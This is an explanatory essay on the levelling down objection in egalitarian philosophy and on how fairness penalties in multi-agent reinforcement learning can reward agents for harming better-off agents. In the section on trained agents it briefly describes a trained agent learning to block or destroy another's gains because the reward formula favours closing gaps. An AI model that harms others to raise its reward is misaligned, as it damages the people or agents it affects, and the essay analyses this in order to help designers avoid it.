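# Levelling down in egalitarian ethics and in inequity-averse reward objectives

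## What is levelling down?

Levelling down is a change that reduces inequality by making some better-off people worse off and nobody better off. If a flood ruins the larger of two farms and spares the smaller, the two farmers are more equal afterwards, but only because one has lost a good deal. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit used cases like this to object to the view that inequality is bad in itself. Anyone who holds that view seems forced to admit that the flood was in one way a change for the better, which many people find absurd.

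Levelling down is also a problem in machine learning, where designers who want a fair system often write a formula that penalises gaps between people, groups or artificial agents. One way to shrink a gap is to destroy the gains of whoever is ahead. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) raises the objection for predictive models, where a fairness requirement might lower the better-off group's utility to match the worse-off group's.

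### Two people, three outcomes

Suppose two people could end up in any of three outcomes. The numbers stand for each person's welfare, meaning how well that person's life goes.

| Outcome | First person | Second person | Gap | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 4 | 6 | 14 |
| B | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| C | 8 | 6 | 2 | 14 |

Moving from A to B is levelling down because the first person loses 6, the second gains nothing, and the gap disappears. Moving from A to C is a transfer, in which the first person gives up 2 and the second receives 2. This narrows the gap and leaves the second person better off.

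Parfit stipulates that each extra unit is a roughly equal benefit, however well off the person who gets it, so going from 4 to 6 helps someone about as much as going from 8 to 10. The units therefore cannot be money, since the same sum usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Without this stipulation, we could not ask whether a benefit matters more when it goes to a worse-off person, because that person's benefit would already be larger. Parfit also assumes that nobody in these examples is more deserving or has a prior claim to the benefits, and he warns that the figures look more precise than the facts behind them. For an artificial agent, "welfare" will mean the reward it collects from its environment, whether or not it has experiences.

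A Pareto improvement is a change that makes at least one person better off and nobody worse off. Going from B to A is one, since the first person gains 6 and the second loses nothing. Levelling down is therefore always the reverse of a Pareto improvement. The transfer is different because moving between A and C in either direction makes one person better off and another worse off, so the gain has to be weighed against the loss. Moving from A to B gives nobody a gain to weigh against the first person's loss.

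A welfare function combines everyone's welfare into one score for an outcome. The simplest adds up the individual welfare levels. *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation* (2026) uses this sum and notes its drawback: a world where half the population has welfare 1 and the other half has 0 scores the same as a world where everybody has 0.5. Other functions give extra weight to low welfare levels or subtract something for inequality. If a function's score rises with every Pareto improvement, it satisfies what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) calls Strong Pareto and can never rank B above A.

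### The main views about distribution

Philosophers disagree about what makes one distribution better than another. Five positions matter for levelling down.

- Egalitarianism is the view that it is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others. The words "in itself" set aside the envy, conflict and domination that inequality can cause. An egalitarian of this kind can object to a gap between two populations that have never heard of each other.
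- Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. Parfit compares this to altitude: people high on a mountain find it hard to breathe, and would find it just as hard if nobody were standing lower down.
- Sufficientarianism is the view that what matters is whether people have enough, measured by a threshold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* (2025) divides it into a positive thesis, that lifting people over the threshold is especially important, and a negative one, that inequalities above the threshold are irrelevant to justice.
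- Maximin ranks outcomes by the welfare of the worst-off person alone. A close relative is the difference principle of the political philosopher John Rawls, which permits social and economic inequalities only if they most benefit the least advantaged.
- Leximin starts in the same way but breaks ties by looking at the next worst-off person, and so on upward.

Different fields use the word "egalitarian" for different things. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy applies it to a whole school of political thought, including people who care mainly about social standing and power and not about shares of anything. Parfit also recognises egalitarians who think inequality is unjust when somebody produces it, but not bad as a state of affairs. They can escape his objection because they never claimed that an outcome is better when a gap disappears. In computer science, "egalitarian" often means maximin,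 as it does in *Privacy, Prediction, and Allocation*, while *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls the same rule "maxmin fairness". Someone who maximises the lowest number need not care about gaps. From here on, "egalitarianism" has only the narrow meaning given in the list.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments about levelling down often slide between three claims about the move from A to B:

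1. B is better than A in one respect.
2. B is better than A all things considered.
3. Someone ought to bring B about.

An egalitarian is committed to saying that B is better in one respect, because it contains less inequality and inequality is bad. It doesn't follow that B is better overall, because most egalitarians also think it better if people are better off, and they have to balance the two. Parfit asks his readers to compare a population in which everyone is at 150 with one in which half are at 199 and half at 200. Most people who value both equality and welfare would call the perfectly equal population worse, since it is only slightly more equal and everyone in it has far less.

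Pluralists, who value both equality and welfare, disagree about how far this balancing should go. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes strong pluralists from moderate ones. Strong pluralists accept that levelling down sometimes makes the outcome better on balance. Moderate pluralists say that it always improves the outcome in one respect but never on balance.

Larry Temkin, in *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, shows how someone can hold the weakest claim and reject the others. He imagines a world in which half the people are blind and another in which everyone is. Temkin, an egalitarian, believes the first world is worse in one respect, because it is unfair that some can see and others cannot. He does not believe it would be better to blind everyone, because he thinks equality matters but "is not all that matters."

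The claim about what someone ought to do is a further step. A flood can level down without anybody having decided anything, so one can ask whether the result is better even when there is no act to judge. Where there is an act, the goodness of its result may not settle whether the act is right. Temkin mentions a position open to egalitarians on which putting out people's eyes is so strictly forbidden that the gain in equality gives no reason to do it. Someone may also feel bound to level down without thinking the result better. For example, a parent who promised two children equal slices of cake, but cut them unequally, may feel bound to trim the larger slice and throw away the excess without believing that this improves the world.

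Parfit's objection is to the claim that levelling down makes an outcome better in one respect. Most egalitarians agree that blinding people is wrong and that a world of blind people is worse overall, so saying this would not count against their view. Some of them reply that a moral theory should be judged only by its overall verdicts. In a later *Utilitas* article, Parfit (2012) rejects that reply, arguing that a theory can be wrong about which facts make an outcome better or worse even if its final rankings look sensible.

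All three claims have rough counterparts in an engineered system. "Better in one respect" corresponds to the penalty for inequality, which is one term in a formula, and "better all things considered" corresponds to the total score. The nearest thing to "ought" is what the system does after it has been trained on that score. A philosopher can value equality and still refuse to blind anyone, but the system has that option only if its designer has built it in.

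### How a machine comes to face the choice

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The designer supplies a reward function, a rule that assigns a number to what happens at each step. After acting and receiving this reward, the agent adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) so that actions that led to high reward become more likely. Over many rounds it tends towards a policy with a high total reward, where later rewards usually count for less than earlier ones.

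In *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems*, Jiang and Lu (2019) give an example in which four agents move about a five-by-five grid that contains a single resource. At each step, an agent on the resource's square receives a reward of 1 and the others receive 0. No two agents can share a square. When the researchers trained each agent to maximise its own reward, which gave it no reason to step aside, the most successful agent averaged 0.88 per step and the least successful got nothing.

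A designer who dislikes that result might reward small gaps instead. Suppose the agents stand at A, with 10 and 4, and the reward depends only on the gap. Raising the second agent to 10, moving both to 7, and cutting the first to 4 all close the gap, so all three earn the same reward. The designer presumably wanted equality to help somebody, but the formula doesn't include that aim, and training reinforces whatever behaviour raised the reward. If blocking a neighbour takes one move and producing something for it takes fifty, trial and error is likely to find blocking first.

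Jiang and Lu's own reward divides the group's average by the agent's distance from that average. An agent therefore earns less the further it is from the average, whether above or below, and agents who are all equal earn more when the average is higher.

Jiang and Lu also tested a simpler kind of agent, with a penalty for inequality subtracted from its own reward, in a simulated factory where five agents gather gems and turn them into parts. Among purely selfish agents, the least productive made 19 parts on average and the most productive made 58. Among agents with the penalty, the least productive still made 19, but the most productive made only 42. This is what levelling down would look like, but it does not prove that levelling down occurred. Jiang and Lu report only the two extremes for individual agents, so the three in the middle may have gained, and the totals are not evidence that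 one agent harmed another.

### Planners and agents

"Fair objective" can mean two different things. One is the score of an impartial planner, which stands outside the group and counts everyone's welfare. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses this first sense when it defines a welfare function as a map from a list of returns (the total rewards collected) to a single measure of social desirability. The planner has no return of its own in the list, and its score would stay the same if the two people in A swapped positions.

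The other is the reward of an inequity-averse agent, which compares others with itself. Hughes, Leibo, Phillips and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, took the standard version from the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt and adapted it for learning agents in social dilemmas, situations in which each agent gains by acting selfishly but all lose if all do so. With two agents it comes to this:

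*utility = own payoff − α × (how far it is behind) − β × (how far it is ahead)*

With more agents, the formula averages an agent's comparisons with all the others. The part with α is called the envy term and the part with β the guilt term, though these names are only metaphors for two subtractions. Fehr and Schmidt argued that α is normally larger than β because most people mind being behind more than being ahead.

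The incentive to level down now depends heavily on whether an agent is behind or ahead. In A the second agent is 6 behind, so it incurs the envy penalty. If it can destroy the first agent's extra 6 without reducing its own payoff, it keeps its 4 and the penalty disappears. Its formula counts the first agent's loss only as a reduction in that penalty. The first agent, which is 6 ahead, would have to give up 6 of its own payoff to remove its guilt penalty, and this would lower its total reward as long as β is below 1, the usual assumption. A planner considering the same move would count the loss of 6 against it unless the planner's formula ignored the better-off, but could still favor the move if it valued equality enough to outweigh the loss.

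Welfare has to mean the reward an agent collects from the environment, before any penalty for inequality. If it meant utility after the penalty, the envious agent would gain from the move to B, and B would not be levelling down. A designer could then turn any act of destruction into a benefit for somebody by raising α.

A single system can contain both kinds of objective. In *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching* (2024), a central planner taxes the agents, shares the proceeds equally, and can be rewarded for a mix of equality and productivity. The agents themselves are inequity-averse in Fehr and Schmidt's sense. Evidence that one objective levels down is not by itself evidence that the other does.

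Philosophers dispute whether B is better than A in even one respect, but an engineer on either side of that dispute can accidentally write a formula that ranks B first. Arithmetic can show which formulas do this. Experiments are needed to find out whether trained agents and predictive models actually harm whoever is ahead, and whether such harm ever does some good later. If penalising gaps causes the harm, then giving priority to the worse-off, guaranteeing a minimum or making the minimum as high as possible might protect people at the bottom without that penalty, but each alternative also has to pass the test of A, B and C.

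## Is there anything good about levelling down?

Parfit and Temkin both think that blinding everyone would make the world worse overall. They disagree about whether closing the gap between the sighted and the blind would be good in any way, even if the losses easily outweigh that good. This matters because if nothing is good about closing the gap, then inequality is not bad in itself, and people who thought they cared about equality probably cared about something else.

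### The objection step by step

Parfit starts from what egalitarians believe and derives something that he expects many of them to find incredible. Laid out in steps, the argument runs:

1. It is in itself bad if some people are worse off than others.
2. If something is bad in itself, its disappearance is in one way a change for the better, however it comes about.
3. When a misfortune brings the better-off down to everyone else's level, inequality disappears.
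4. So this misfortune is in one way a change for the better, although it is worse for some people and better for nobody.
5. But such a misfortune is not in any way a change for the better.
6. So inequality is not bad in itself.

The claim that there is nothing good about such a misfortune is a judgment about cases, and Parfit offers no proof of it. Before discussing levelling down, he considers a different complaint, that egalitarians would have a reason to take single eyes from some of the sighted and give them to the blind. Many people would find that horrifying. Parfit asks them to imagine that, after some genetic change, all babies are born as twins, one sighted and one blind, and that surgeons always move one eye from the sighted twin to the other. He is inclined to think this policy justified. Even if it is not, it is much better for the twins who would otherwise be blind. By contrast,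 Parfit thinks many people cannot believe that there would be something good about removing the eyes and giving them to nobody.

Parfit's later version of the case, in *Another Defence of the Priority View* (2012), is harsher because the worse-off lose too. Some people see well and others are partly blind, and then everyone becomes completely blind. This removes the inequality, so anyone who thinks inequality is bad in itself has to welcome something about the change.

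### Telic and deontic egalitarians

The argument begins with the claim that inequality is bad, so it can be a problem only for people who accept that claim. Parfit calls them telic egalitarians (short for "teleological") because they want equality to make the outcome better. Those he calls deontic egalitarians think inequality is unjust when somebody has wrongly produced it, but not bad in itself. They may still aim for equality, for instance because they think people have a right to equal shares.

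Parfit illustrates the difference between telic and deontic egalitarianism with an example. Some people agree to divide resources equally, but before they can do so, the wind scatters the resources unequally among them. A telic egalitarian thinks this result is bad and sees a reason to redistribute. A deontic egalitarian may see nothing to correct, because the wind is not an agent and has wronged nobody.

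Deontic egalitarians can therefore say that nothing is good about the flood that ruins the larger farm. They can hold that we have a reason to remove inequality only when, and only because, doing so benefits the people who are worse off. Parfit thinks that this lets them avoid the objection altogether, but leaves them unable to object to some inequalities. He imagines a divided world, in which two populations live on either side of an ocean that nobody has crossed. Either half the people are at 100 and half at 200, or everyone is at 140. The average is lower in the equal world (140 against 150), but some people will still think that world is better. If their reason is the inequality, they have to appeal to the telic view, because nobody produced or maintained the inequality. The telic view also seems to imply that it is bad that Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than we are, which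 some people find strange.

In *What Should Egalitarians Believe?*, O'Neill (2008) argues that the deontic view is also open to the levelling down objection. He restates the objection in terms of reasons for acting, asking whether we could have any reason to bring about equality if doing so made everybody worse off. Many people would find the idea of such a reason as absurd as the claim targeted by the original objection. Yet someone who believes in a duty of justice to promote equal shares may have to accept it, just as the parent with the unequal slices of cake feels bound to throw some away. O'Neill concedes that a deontic egalitarian could recognise only reasons to level up, but he thinks this would be a peculiar and watered-down egalitarianism.

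O'Neill seems right that calling an egalitarian view "deontic" does not by itself protect it from the levelling down objection, since one can fulfil a duty to make shares equal by destroying the larger share. But the version he calls peculiar is more defensible than he allows. Deontic egalitarians can avoid the objection by specifying that the duty is owed to the people at the bottom. Those people then have a claim to be raised to the level of the others, and it is hard to see why they should also have a claim that the others come down.

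### The pluralist reply

Most telic egalitarians are moderate pluralists. They hold that equality is one value among several, so levelling down is good in one way but never good on balance. Critics sometimes dismiss this position as trivial because they think a value that is always outweighed by welfare cannot matter much.

Parfit, though a critic of the moderates, defends them against this charge. Suppose everyone is at 100, and then half the people stay there while the other half rise to 101, 110 or 200. The higher they rise, the greater the inequality, but also the greater the benefit to them. If nobody loses, a large gap can open only because somebody has gained a lot, so the loss of equality and the gain in welfare grow roughly together. A moderate can consistently hold that the gain in welfare outweighs the loss of equality in every case of this kind, but not always in other cases.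 For example, the moderate may prefer everyone at 100 to a world with half at 70 and half at 200, even though the better-off would gain more than three times what the worse-off would lose. This view gives equality real weight but never favours levelling down. How much weight the moderate can give equality before the claim fails depends on how one measures inequality.

O'Neill considers the pluralist reply definitive. Only a "one-eyed" egalitarian, who thinks equality outweighs every other consideration, would have to level down whenever possible, and almost nobody holds that view.

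Pluralist egalitarians need not recommend levelling down, because they can hold that the losses outweigh the good in it. Parfit objects to a claim they openly accept, that there is any good in it to outweigh. Suppose someone believed that a famine is in one way better if it begins on a Tuesday, though never by enough to change which of two outcomes is better. That person's final verdicts might all be sensible, but we would still think the person mistaken about what makes famines bad. In Parfit's view, egalitarians who find something good in universal blindness make the same general kind of mistake.

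Some egalitarians accept this consequence without embarrassment. Parfit quotes Christopher Ake on someone who comes into good fortune, perhaps entirely through their own efforts. Ake says that imposing a burden on this person merely to restore equality would, strictly speaking, be just, although other considerations would override the claim of justice. Ake and Parfit could agree about every policy and still disagree about this case. The pluralist reply cannot settle their disagreement, because both can accept it.

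### Better for whom?

Temkin tries to defend the claim itself. He suspects that levelling down seems obviously pointless because people rely, usually without noticing, on a principle he calls the Slogan. According to the Slogan, an outcome cannot be better or worse in any respect unless it is better or worse for someone in some respect. Other philosophers call such principles person-affecting. If the Slogan is true, Parfit's objection succeeds. When the first person drops from 10 to 4 and the second stays at 4, nobody is better off in any respect, so nothing about the outcome can be better.

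The words "in any respect" are essential. Without them, the principle would be only that an outcome cannot be better overall unless it is better for someone. That would rule out preferring a world of blind people, but Temkin never said that we should prefer one.

He thinks the principle is false, and his first counterexample concerns future people. One generation can have children at once and use up natural resources, or it can wait a few years and conserve them. If it waits, the parents will be slightly worse off, but their children will be much better off than the children they would otherwise have had. These will be different children, since they are conceived at different times. The children born into the depleted world cannot complain that the policy made them worse off, because otherwise they would never have existed. So using up the resources is worse for nobody, yet most people still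 think it is the worse policy.

A defender of the principle might reply that it was meant only for choices that do not affect who exists. Temkin's second example has the same people in both outcomes. In one afterlife, saints and sinners each fare as well as they deserve. In the other, the saints are just as well off, but the sinners fare better than the saints. The second afterlife is worse for nobody. Anyone who thinks there is something bad about the most evil murderers faring better than the most benign saints has to reject the principle.

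The economist and philosopher John Broome offered a way to keep something like it. He agreed that the second afterlife may be worse, but said this is because it is worse for the saints, who suffer an injustice. Temkin finds this hard to believe if the saints live in a separate heaven and have never heard of the sinners, or if they know about the sinners and are pleased for them. He also imagines a world containing only sinners, who enjoy far more than they deserve. The injustice there can hardly be bad for them. Broome answered that retributive justice concerns only how people fare compared with others, so a world of prosperous sinners contains no injustice. But people who believe in deserved punishment usually think it should fit the crime, not merely that worse criminals should fare worse than lesser ones.

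Broome's reply would also cause problems for opponents of equality who used it. If people can suffer from an injustice that they don't know about and that changes nothing else in their lives, then perhaps the worse-off suffer from inequality in the same way. Levelling down would then be better for somebody in one respect, and the principle would no longer count against it.

Temkin thinks this difficulty is general. If we take a narrow view of welfare, on which only conscious experiences count, then some things, such as justice, can plausibly make an outcome better without being good for anyone, and the principle looks false. If we take a broad view, on which it is good for people to have their deepest desires fulfilled, then inequality is bad for people who deeply desire equality, and the principle cannot be used to dismiss this objection to inequality. The principle threatens equality only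 on an account of welfare broad enough to make the principle believable but narrow enough to leave equality out, and he argues that nobody has shown such an account to be correct.

Parfit does not defend the principle either. He thinks the example of the saints comes too close to the point in dispute, since it compares how some people fare with how others do. He asks instead whether it would be better if the murderers simply fared worse. He says no, because he doubts that anyone has the kind of free will that deserved suffering would require. But this reason is specific to retribution. If he came to believe in that kind of free will, he could not reject retribution merely by saying that it does nobody any good. So even people who do not believe in desert may find that they reject retribution for reasons other than the principle.

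### Can the objection stand without the principle?

If Temkin is right about where the objection gets its force, refuting the principle should make the objection much weaker. Parfit denies this. One can believe that it is sometimes better if people keep their promises, even when this benefits no one, and still believe that there is nothing good about everyone becoming equally badly off. The objection depends only on the second belief. If the principle is false, a change may be in some way better without being better for anybody, but it doesn't follow that levelling down is such a change.

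Temkin says that he does not understand people who give up the principle and still find the objection crushing. He thinks they are left with only a denial of what egalitarians assert, and "an insistent denial hardly constitutes an argument." This is a fair criticism, but it also applies to Temkin. He argues that it is unfair for some people to be blind through no fault of their own while others can see, and that unfairness is bad. An opponent can agree that this is unfair but deny that the unfairness makes the outcome worse when correcting it would help nobody. Both sides are then reporting their intuitions about the case.

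Either side can at best look for a more revealing case, and Temkin (2003) offers one in *Egalitarianism Defended*. Parents sometimes comfort a child who is afraid of death by saying that everyone dies. Now suppose that a few people, including Katie, find some rare berries and become immortal. A child asks why she has to die when Katie doesn't, and complains that it isn't fair. Temkin thinks she is right. The berries have not made her worse off, but he thinks the situation is terribly unfair, and to that extent bad, even if she never finds out about Katie.

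This example is more persuasive than the one about blindness. It would be odd to tell the child that there is nothing unfair about her situation. But the example may persuade us partly because we picture her grief and wish she could have a berry too. To test the egalitarian claim, we have to suppose that no more berries exist, that the child knows nothing about any of this, and that Katie then loses her immortality. Some readers who agreed about the unfairness will deny that this loss is good in any way. They might conclude that unfairness matters only when something can be done for the person who suffers it.

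Other critics of equality have tried to repair the principle. Temkin names Nils Holtug, Brett Doran and Campbell Brown as advocates of a "wide" person-affecting view, which judges outcomes by how well people fare in each, whoever they are. This solves the problem about future generations, because the children in the conserved world fare better than the different children in the depleted one, but it does not solve the case of the saints and sinners, because it still counts only welfare. The philosopher Roger Crisp therefore limits his principle to choices that do not affect who will exist, and makes an exception for desert. Temkin asks why desert should be the only exception. If desert can count even though it is not a kind of welfare, excluding fairness between people requires a further argument.

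That seems a good reply to Crisp. It is weaker against Parfit, who never tried to deduce his judgment from a theory of what can count. Parfit also suggests why people might have misread their own convictions. In ordinary life, making shares more equal nearly always means giving more to those who have less, so someone who wants wealth to be distributed more equally may never have had to ask whether they value equality itself or the good of the people at the bottom. Levelling down separates the two, because it closes the gap and gives the people at the bottom nothing. If someone finds no appeal in that, perhaps equality was not what they cared about.

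Parfit says that the levelling down objection has considerable force but is not decisive, and that it is not absurd to think a misfortune shared by everyone is in one way better because it leaves them equal. That assessment seems right so far. Temkin has shown that a familiar and tempting reason for dismissing equality is a bad one, but people who see no value in levelling down when they consider it directly need not change their minds.

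### Equality on condition that somebody gains

An egalitarian who shares Parfit's reaction might try to hold on to the value of equality without accepting that levelling down is in any way good. One proposal, conditional egalitarianism, is that equality has value only when achieving it makes somebody better off, so equality achieved by levelling down has none. The 2025 *Egalitarianism* entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits Thomas Christiano and Will Braynen with a related idea, that egalitarians want people to have equal shares of something worth having and so can plausibly deny that destroying it fits their deepest commitments.

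This is an attractive description of what many egalitarians want, but it runs into trouble if it is meant as a claim about which outcomes are better with respect to equality. Suppose two people have 10 and 4 in outcome A, 4 each in B, and 5 each in D. Moving from A to D benefits the second person and removes the gap, so the conditional egalitarian should say that D is better than A with respect to equality. D and B are both perfectly equal, so neither seems better than the other in that respect. It then appears to follow that B is also better than A with respect to equality, which is the conclusion the condition was supposed to prevent.

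The conditional egalitarian could say that D is better than B because everyone has more, but that is a fact about welfare. They could instead say that the value of B's equality depends on what we compare B with. It would be worth nothing compared with A, because nobody gains from moving to B, but it would be worth something compared with an outcome in which the two people have 12 and 3, because the second person gains 1. B is the same in both comparisons, so this is a strange kind of value for an outcome to have in itself.

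Conditional egalitarianism is much less strange as a claim about reasons. My reasons for doing things for people may well depend on where they start and whether I would be helping them. The view therefore makes most sense as a version of the deontic view on which the duty is to benefit the worse-off. An egalitarian who adopts this version no longer has grounds for saying that inequality makes the unequal half of the divided-world comparison a worse state of affairs.

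### What inequality does to relations between people

O'Neill thinks telic egalitarians have made their ideal needlessly mysterious by treating equality as a pattern in a list of numbers. In his view, inequality is bad because it lets some people dominate others, marks people as inferior, weakens their self-respect, encourages servility and damages fellow feeling. None of this can happen between two populations that have never met, so he sees no egalitarian reason to care about a gap between them.

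O'Neill says that levelling down can be in one way good even on this view, which gives an equal pattern no value by itself and so might seem to avoid the objection. He compares a society in which half the people are at 100 and half at 150 with one in which everyone is at 99. The first might be affluent but divided by class, with a good deal of servility and exploitation that the second doesn't have. O'Neill thinks that moving from the first to the second is in one way an improvement, and could be one overall, even though everyone ends up worse off and half the people lose about a third of what they had.

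This makes the disputed claim easier to believe, because O'Neill can point to an improvement other than the smaller gap in wealth, but it also changes the claim. If an earthquake destroyed half the masters' wealth and left them as much in charge as before, O'Neill would have no reason to think anything had improved. And if a less destructive reform could end the servility, nothing would be good about the loss of wealth.

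Being free of a master is presumably good for the former servant, so the 99 must already include that benefit. The new society can be better in a way that the figures leave out only if equal relations have some value beyond what they do for the people in them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry defends this idea with the example of care workers who talk to an old person as if to a small child. This can damage people's health, but according to the entry it would be wrong even if the person did not recognise the disrespect and was unaffected by it. The entry also notes that some philosophers find such impersonal value mysterious. O'Neill's egalitarian therefore needs what Temkin argued for, a good that is not good for anyone, although ending domination is a more promising candidate for such a good than removing a difference between two numbers.

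The encyclopedia entry also argues that levelling down can be a reasonable policy when the good in question is power, status or something else whose value depends on how much others have. Its example is voting. If some people have two votes and others have one, it is sensible to take the extra votes away. But this is levelling down only if we count ballots. With one voter of each kind, removing the extra ballot raises the other voter's share of the total from a third to a half. Influence is what matters about votes, and the policy transfers it from one voter to the other.

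Other goods are mixed. A good education helps people beat their rivals to a job, and it also helps them understand things. Making the best schools worse might improve other pupils' chances of getting the job, but nobody would gain the understanding that pupils at those schools lost. Whether a policy counts as levelling down therefore depends on what the numbers measure. This doesn't defend the move from A to B, because those numbers measure welfare and the second person gains none.

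### What does "better in one respect" mean?

The whole dispute relies on the notion of being better in some respect, which its participants seldom define. Brown (2003), in *Giving Up Levelling Down*, argues that the levelling-down objection relies far too heavily on this unanalysed notion. On Brown's analysis, prioritarians are as vulnerable to it as egalitarians, so anyone who wants to use the objection must either find a better analysis or give up the objection. Temkin draws on Ingmar Persson for a related charge, that giving priority to the worse-off also conflicts with the person-affecting spirit of the objection.

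A small calculation shows why the phrase needs analysis. Suppose we score outcomes for two people by taking their total welfare and subtracting half the gap between them. We get the same score if we multiply the worse-off person's welfare by 1.5 and the better-off person's by 0.5, then add the results.

| Outcome | Welfare | Total minus half the gap | 1.5 × lower + 0.5 × higher |
|---|---|---|---|
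| A | 10 and 4 | 14 − 3 = 11 | 6 + 5 = 11 |
| B | 4 and 4 | 8 − 0 = 8 | 6 + 2 = 8 |
| C | 8 and 6 | 14 − 1 = 13 | 9 + 4 = 13 |

The two methods give the same result here and for every other pair of numbers, because they are the same formula written in two ways. In the first version, moving from A to B improves one term, the penalty, which falls from 3 to 0. In the second, neither term improves, since the worse-off person's contribution stays at 6 and the better-off person's falls from 5 to 2. We therefore cannot tell from the ranking of outcomes whether B is better than A in one respect.

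An egalitarian may answer that the first version is the more transparent one, because the weights in the second depend on who is worse off than whom and so still involve a comparison between the two people. That may be right, but then we are identifying the respects by asking why somebody would score outcomes this way, rather than by reading them off the formula. Parfit seems to have this in mind when he says that a theory should be right about which facts can make outcomes better or worse. "Better in one respect" then means that some fact about the outcome is a reason for thinking it better. This gives the phrase a meaning, but it makes disagreements about it hard to resolve, since two people could rank every possible outcome alike and still give different reasons.

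### Which dispute matters when choosing an objective?

The designer of a reward objective can mostly ignore that disagreement. An agent trained to maximise a score learns from the score, and the two formulas in the table would give it the same score for everything it did, so it makes no difference to the agent whether its designer sides with Parfit or with Temkin. It does matter whether the total can rise when somebody loses and nobody gains. The moderate pluralist promises that this will never happen, but a designer has to check that the objective rules it out.

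With a penalty of half the gap, A beats B by 11 to 8, but small changes to the reward can reverse that ranking. If the designer triples the penalty, A scores 5 while B still scores 8, and the agent has a reason to level down. A reward based only on the gap is even worse. It corresponds to what Parfit calls Pure Egalitarianism, the view that only equality matters, so the pluralist reply can't be used to defend it.

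The argument about "one respect" still bears on the earlier decision of whether the objective should include a penalty for gaps at all. If a designer imagines the gap closing with no benefit to anyone and sees nothing good in it, they are using the penalty as a proxy for some other aim, probably helping whoever has least. The proxy may work well enough while the agent has easy ways of helping them, but it works poorly when harming whoever is better off is easier.

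## Which fairness formulas reward harming the better-off?

Moderate pluralists hold that levelling down never makes an outcome better overall. One can check whether a planner's formula fits this view by slightly raising the best-off person's welfare, keeping everyone else's fixed, and recalculating the score. If the score rises, removing the gain would lower it again. If the score stays the same, the planner has no reason either to remove the gain or to leave it. If the score falls, removing the gain would raise it, so the formula rewards levelling down.

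The test uses the best-off person because, under the penalties discussed below, an extra unit raises the score least when it goes to that person. If the score rises when the best-off person gains, it rises when anyone else does. The result can differ between outcomes, so a formula is safe only if its score rises in every outcome the system might reach. If the score stays the same when the best-off person gains, the formula gives weak protection, since any small advantage from harming that person, such as saving a move, could lead a trained system to do it. The test applies to impartial planners, and an inequity-averse agent's reward needs a separate calculation.

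### Penalties for gaps

The most direct way to penalise inequality is to add up the gaps between every pair of people and subtract some multiple of the result:

*score = total welfare − λ × (sum of all pairwise gaps)*

The designer chooses λ, the weight on inequality. If the best-off of *n* people gains one unit, the total rises by 1. That person's lead over each of the other *n* − 1 people also grows by 1, so the penalty rises by λ(*n* − 1). The score therefore changes by 1 − λ(*n* − 1), which is negative when λ is greater than 1/(*n* − 1).

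With two people the threshold is 1, which is why subtracting half the gap left A ahead of B, while subtracting one and a half times the gap put B ahead. The threshold drops quickly as people are added. If λ stays at 0.5 and a third person has 4, the outcome (10, 4, 4) has a total of 18 and gaps adding up to 12, so it scores 12, the same as (4, 4, 4). With a fourth person who also has 4, the unequal outcome scores 13 and the equal one scores 16. The planner now gains by destroying the first person's extra 6, although neither λ nor the amount that person started with has changed. With 101 people, λ would have to be below 0.01 for the unequal outcome to score higher.

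### Gustafsson's limit on the weight of equality

The same threshold creates a problem for pluralist philosophers. Temkin favours measuring the badness of inequality by adding up the differences between people who are worse off through no fault of their own and those who are better off, reasoning that if it is bad for one person to be in that position, it must be worse for two. In *The Levelling-Down Objection and the Additive Measure of the Badness of Inequality*, Gustafsson (2020) imagines a population of *n* people with one person at welfare level 2 and everybody else at 1, then lowers that one person to 1. This always removes one unit of welfare, but it removes *n* − 1 units of inequality, which grows without limit as the population grows.

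Anyone who thinks this change is never an improvement on balance must give each unit of inequality a weight below 1/(*n* − 1). If the weight must be the same for every population size, it must be zero or arbitrarily close to zero. Gustafsson concludes that the levelling down objection still threatens pluralists who use Temkin's measure, because avoiding the objection leaves equality with almost no influence on which outcomes are better.

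Gustafsson rejects two ways to avoid this problem. The first is to cap the total weight given to the badness of inequality, but the cap would have to be tiny to stop inequality from outweighing a tiny loss of welfare. The second, suggested by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, is to treat equal relations between people as good, in addition to treating unequal ones as bad. This makes the problem worse, because levelling down increases the number of equal pairs by *n* − 1.

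The argument works against someone who accepts Temkin's additive measure, uses the same weight for every population, and denies that levelling down is ever better on balance. A strong pluralist can drop the last claim. A moderate pluralist seems to do best by giving up the fixed weight. Suppose the weight is 0.5 divided by *n* − 1. At any population size, an extra unit then counts for 1.5 if it goes to the worst-off person and 0.5 if it goes to the best-off person. Equality therefore has a large effect on the score, but levelling down never raises it.

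Gustafsson accepts that measures based on average differences escape his argument, but points out that they abandon the simple addition that Temkin found compelling. Oddly, they also make the gap between two particular people matter less when more people are born elsewhere. A philosopher may find that hard to accept, but it should bother a designer much less, since the designer usually knows how many agents there are and can divide the penalty by *n* − 1. The danger is that someone adds agents later and forgets to update the divisor.

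### Penalties for variance

Many designers penalise variance instead. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, so one person who is far from the mean adds more to it than several who are close. The score is:

*score = mean welfare − λ × variance*

If someone with welfare *x* gains a tiny amount, the mean rises by 1/*n* of that amount. The variance changes by 2(*x* − mean)/*n* times the same amount. The variance penalty therefore outweighs the rise in the mean when *x* is more than 1/(2λ) above the mean.

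Unlike a penalty for gaps, a variance penalty rewards harming the better-off in some outcomes, however small λ is. A smaller λ only increases how far above the mean someone must be before this happens. Someone who keeps gaining while the others stay the same will eventually get that far, because the mean rises only 1/*n* as fast as that person's welfare.

With λ at 0.5, the line is 1 above the mean. The mean in A is 7 and the first person has 10, so the planner gains by harming them, but it would stop before reaching B. Cutting the first person to 6 gives a score of 4.5, compared with 4 for B and 2.5 for A. The first person is then exactly 1 above the new mean, and any further cut would lower the score. Variance penalties therefore tend to reduce large leads but not small ones.

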